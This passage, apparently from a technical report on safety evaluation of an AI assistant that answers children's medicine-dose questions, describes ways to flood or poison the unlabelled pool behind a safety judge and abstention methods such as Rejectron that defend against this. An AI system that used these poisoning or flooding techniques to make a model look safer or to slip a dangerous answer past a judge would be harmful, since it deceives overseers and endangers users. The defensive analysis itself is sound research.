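Anyone who can talk to the assistant can add conversations to the unlabelled pool. If attackers add 1,000 conversations with safe answers that the judge wrongly flags, the flag rate rises from 8% to 8.9%, and the failure rate estimated after the error-rate correction rises from 4.7% to 5.9%. Someone who wanted the assistant to look safer could add 100,000 harmless greetings, which would roughly halve the pool's failure rate.

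Labelling a fresh random sample would give a correct failure rate for the contaminated pool, but not for genuine users. To estimate the rate for genuine users, the developer has to identify which conversations came from attackers, or at least limit how much any one account can contribute to the pool.

Attackers can do more damage with fewer inputs if the developer also uses the pool to train a judge. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) studied image classifiers that learn from a few labels and from their own predictions on unlabelled images. An attacker who added malicious images equal to 0.1% of the unlabelled set could make a classifier give a chosen image any label the attacker wanted. Earlier attacks on labelled training data typically had to alter about 1% of it. More accurate training methods tended to be more vulnerable.

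In a pool of 100,000 conversations, 0.1% is 100. Adding that many can change the pool's failure rate by at most about a tenth of a percentage point, so an evaluator who monitored only the rate would probably not notice the attack. It could still teach the judge to pass one particular dangerous answer.

Carlini attacked several training methods, including FixMatch, which Dinută and colleagues later used to train text safety classifiers. Such classifiers could be vulnerable too, but Carlini tested only images, and there seems to be no comparable published test on a safety classifier. His attacker also knew some of the labelled examples, which may be hard to obtain for a private judge. Carlini proposed two defences that partly mitigate the attack by finding and removing the malicious images. People could instead review the whole unlabelled set, but that would remove the reason for using unlabelled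 data.

### Learning with the option to abstain

Goldwasser and colleagues studied what guarantees are possible when a classifier is trained on ordinary labelled examples and an adversary then chooses its test inputs. A classifier that must label every input cannot be guaranteed to make few mistakes in this setting, so they let it abstain and use the whole batch of new, unlabelled inputs to decide when.

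They illustrate the idea with intervals on a line. Suppose the assistant's answers are unsafe only for children within a single unknown range of weights. The labelled answers were unsafe for children of 14.5 kg and 16 kg, and safe for children of 12 kg and 20 kg. Answers for children from 14.5 to 16 kg must then be unsafe, and answers for children of 12 kg or less, or 20 kg or more, must be safe. A classifier that abstains between 12 and 14.5 kg and between 16 and 20 kg makes no mistakes.

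Suppose the labelled answers, for weights of 5, 8, 12, 20 and 30 kg, were all safe. If there is an unsafe range, it must lie inside one of the gaps between these weights or beyond either end. The classifier can abstain in gaps that contain more than ten of the new questions and call everything else safe, so it makes at most ten mistakes. If an attacker sends 500 questions about a 15 kg child, the classifier abstains on all of them. If the attacker sends only ten, the classifier may call them all safe, but it still makes at most ten mistakes.

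Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, generalises this to other kinds of classifier:

1. Train a classifier $h$ that makes as few mistakes as possible on the labelled examples.
2. Look for another classifier $c$ of the same type that agrees with $h$ on the labelled examples but disagrees with it on as many of the new inputs as possible.
3. Abstain on every input where $c$ and $h$ disagree.
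4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the remaining inputs until no such classifier disagrees with $h$ on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs.

In step 2, the algorithm chooses $c$ to maximise

$$\text{disagreement on new inputs} - \Lambda \times \text{disagreement on labelled examples}$$

Both are shares, and the first counts only inputs the algorithm has not yet rejected. With $n$ labelled examples and $n$ new inputs, $\Lambda$ is normally $n+1$, so one disagreement on a labelled example outweighs disagreement on every new input. Each round rejects more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs, so there are at most $1/\varepsilon$ rounds.

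This limits mistakes because the true labelling rule is one of the candidates for $c$. It agrees with $h$ on every labelled example, so if it disagreed with $h$ on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the remaining inputs, the algorithm would have kept running. The algorithm also never rejects a labelled example, and since other ordinary inputs come from the same distribution, it rarely rejects those either.

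The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the classifier is wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the adversary's inputs and abstains on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs, where

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2(2n)} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a type of classifier is. It is the size of the largest set of points that classifiers of that type can label in every possible way. For intervals, $d = 2$. The guarantee holds even if the adversary knows the algorithm, the labelled examples and $h$.

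For intervals with $\delta = 5\%$, 400 labels give $\varepsilon = 32\%$, and 100,000 labels give $\varepsilon = 2.7\%$. Rejectron may do much better in practice, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some problems no method can improve on the general $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate.

#### Conditions and abstention rates

The rule that determines the right label must stay the same. If the recommended dose of a medicine changes, old labels may be wrong for new questions. The true rule must also belong to a known, limited class of classifiers. If the best classifier in the class is wrong at a rate $\eta$, no method can guarantee that mistakes and abstentions together stay below about $\sqrt{\eta/8}$, which is 3.5% for $\eta = 1\%$. The new inputs must be available as a batch, although a developer could run the method once a day and investigate the rejected inputs afterwards.

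Goldwasser and colleagues do not discuss language models, so applying their result to safety evaluation is an inference. An input would probably be a question and the assistant's answer, and the classifier would be a judge that predicts the pharmacists' verdict. The guarantee would then limit the judge's mistakes, not the assistant's failures. It would also have little practical use for a judge based on a large language model, because such a model is so flexible that $\varepsilon$ would exceed 100% for any realistic number of labels, and no known method is certain to find the best classifier in steps 1 and 2.

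The guarantee also does not limit how often the classifier abstains on the adversary's inputs. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) explains that no guarantee can do this in general, because the new inputs may have nothing in common with the old. The upper bound that does hold is the ordinary abstention rate plus the total variation distance between the old and new input distributions. If 90% of traffic came from region A, the classifier could abstain on about 89% of all traffic, or slightly more.

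Ordinary parents could suffer as a result. Region A makes up 1% of ordinary traffic, so a classifier could abstain on almost every question about children's doses and still abstain on only about 1% of ordinary traffic overall. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that abstaining more often for some groups can be harmful, and that collecting more diverse training data is preferable. For the same reason, abstaining on every Yoruba conversation would be worse than finding a pharmacist who reads Yoruba.

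#### Experiments and later work

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simpler version of the idea on handwritten letters. They trained a classifier on eight lower-case letters, found one misclassified image of each, and added 3,000 almost identical copies of each image to the test set. They first tried SelectiveNet, an existing method that decides whether to abstain on each input without using the other test inputs. Its error rate was 77% on this set, compared with 0.02% on ordinary letters. The simpler version trained a second model to distinguish training images from test images and abstained on those that clearly came from the test set. With a suitable threshold, it made few mistakes and rarely rejected ordinary letters. The copies were easy to detect because there were thousands of them, even though each looked normal by itself. This method would be less effective against an attacker who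 varied the inputs more.

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) builds on Rejectron to test whether a change in the inputs is harmful. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to sequences of actions, such as driving. Its system learns from an expert's recorded actions in one environment and from recordings without the actions in a second. It compares its main policy with a small set of alternatives that also fit the expert's recorded actions, and stops as soon as any of them would act differently. In theory, it rarely stops in the first environment, and in the second it does nearly as well as the expert until it stops. The paper does not cover language-model evaluation, but a similar rule might be useful for testing coding agents, whose failures can develop over many steps.

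### What an evaluator can still report

None of the possible responses to an attack restores the original 6% as an estimate for all traffic. They support different kinds of claim.

| Response | Claim it can support | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | The judge makes few mistakes on the inputs it accepts | It may accept very few |
| Report a sensitivity range | The failure rate lies within these limits if selection was no stronger than assumed | The data cannot show how strong selection was |
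| Label a fresh random sample of suspicious inputs | This was the failure rate for those inputs in that period | Attackers may change their questions |
| Search for failures | The model can fail in these ways | A search success rate is not a failure rate in use |

To calculate a sensitivity range, the evaluator can assume that attackers choose failing questions up to $\Gamma$ times as readily as safe ones. If a region's ordinary failure rate is $p$, its highest possible rate under attack is

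$$\frac{\Gamma p}{\Gamma p + 1 - p}$$

For region A, with $p = 50\%$, the limit is 67% if $\Gamma = 2$ and 83% if $\Gamma = 5$. If region A makes up 90% of traffic, the overall rate could reach 61% or 76%, respectively, assuming the rate elsewhere stays the same. These figures show how quickly a conclusion changes as the assumption weakens. They do not cover an attacker who repeats one failing question, because $\Gamma$ then has no limit.

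Fresh labels depend on fewer assumptions. Suppose the developer notices the sudden growth in questions about children's doses and has the pharmacists label 20 randomly chosen new answers. If the ordinary unsafe rate of 50% still applied, all 20 would be unsafe in only about one such sample in a million. Finding all 20 unsafe would therefore be strong evidence that something other than the region's share of traffic had changed, even if nobody knew the missing weights were responsible. The developer should also label some inputs that do not look suspicious, since a careful attacker will try to avoid attention.

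Reports of adversarial searches need to describe the methods, the number of attempts and the failures that people confirmed. A failure percentage alone is hard to interpret because, as with other generated tests, it depends on the mix of inputs. In Yang and colleagues' data, the average share of unsafe responses across the four models ranged from 6% for one kind of alteration to 91% for another. Results on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts also did not reliably predict behaviour in ordinary use.

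Developers can reasonably argue that an estimate for ordinary use is still useful because most users are not attackers. If attackers send 1% of the traffic and succeed every time, the overall failure rate rises only from 6% to 6.9%. As long as ordinary users keep asking similar questions, developers can still rely on the pharmacists' labels to judge whether the assistant is safe enough for parents, or safer than the previous version. The argument is weaker when one successful attack can do far more harm than an ordinary failure, because the failure rate counts both equally.
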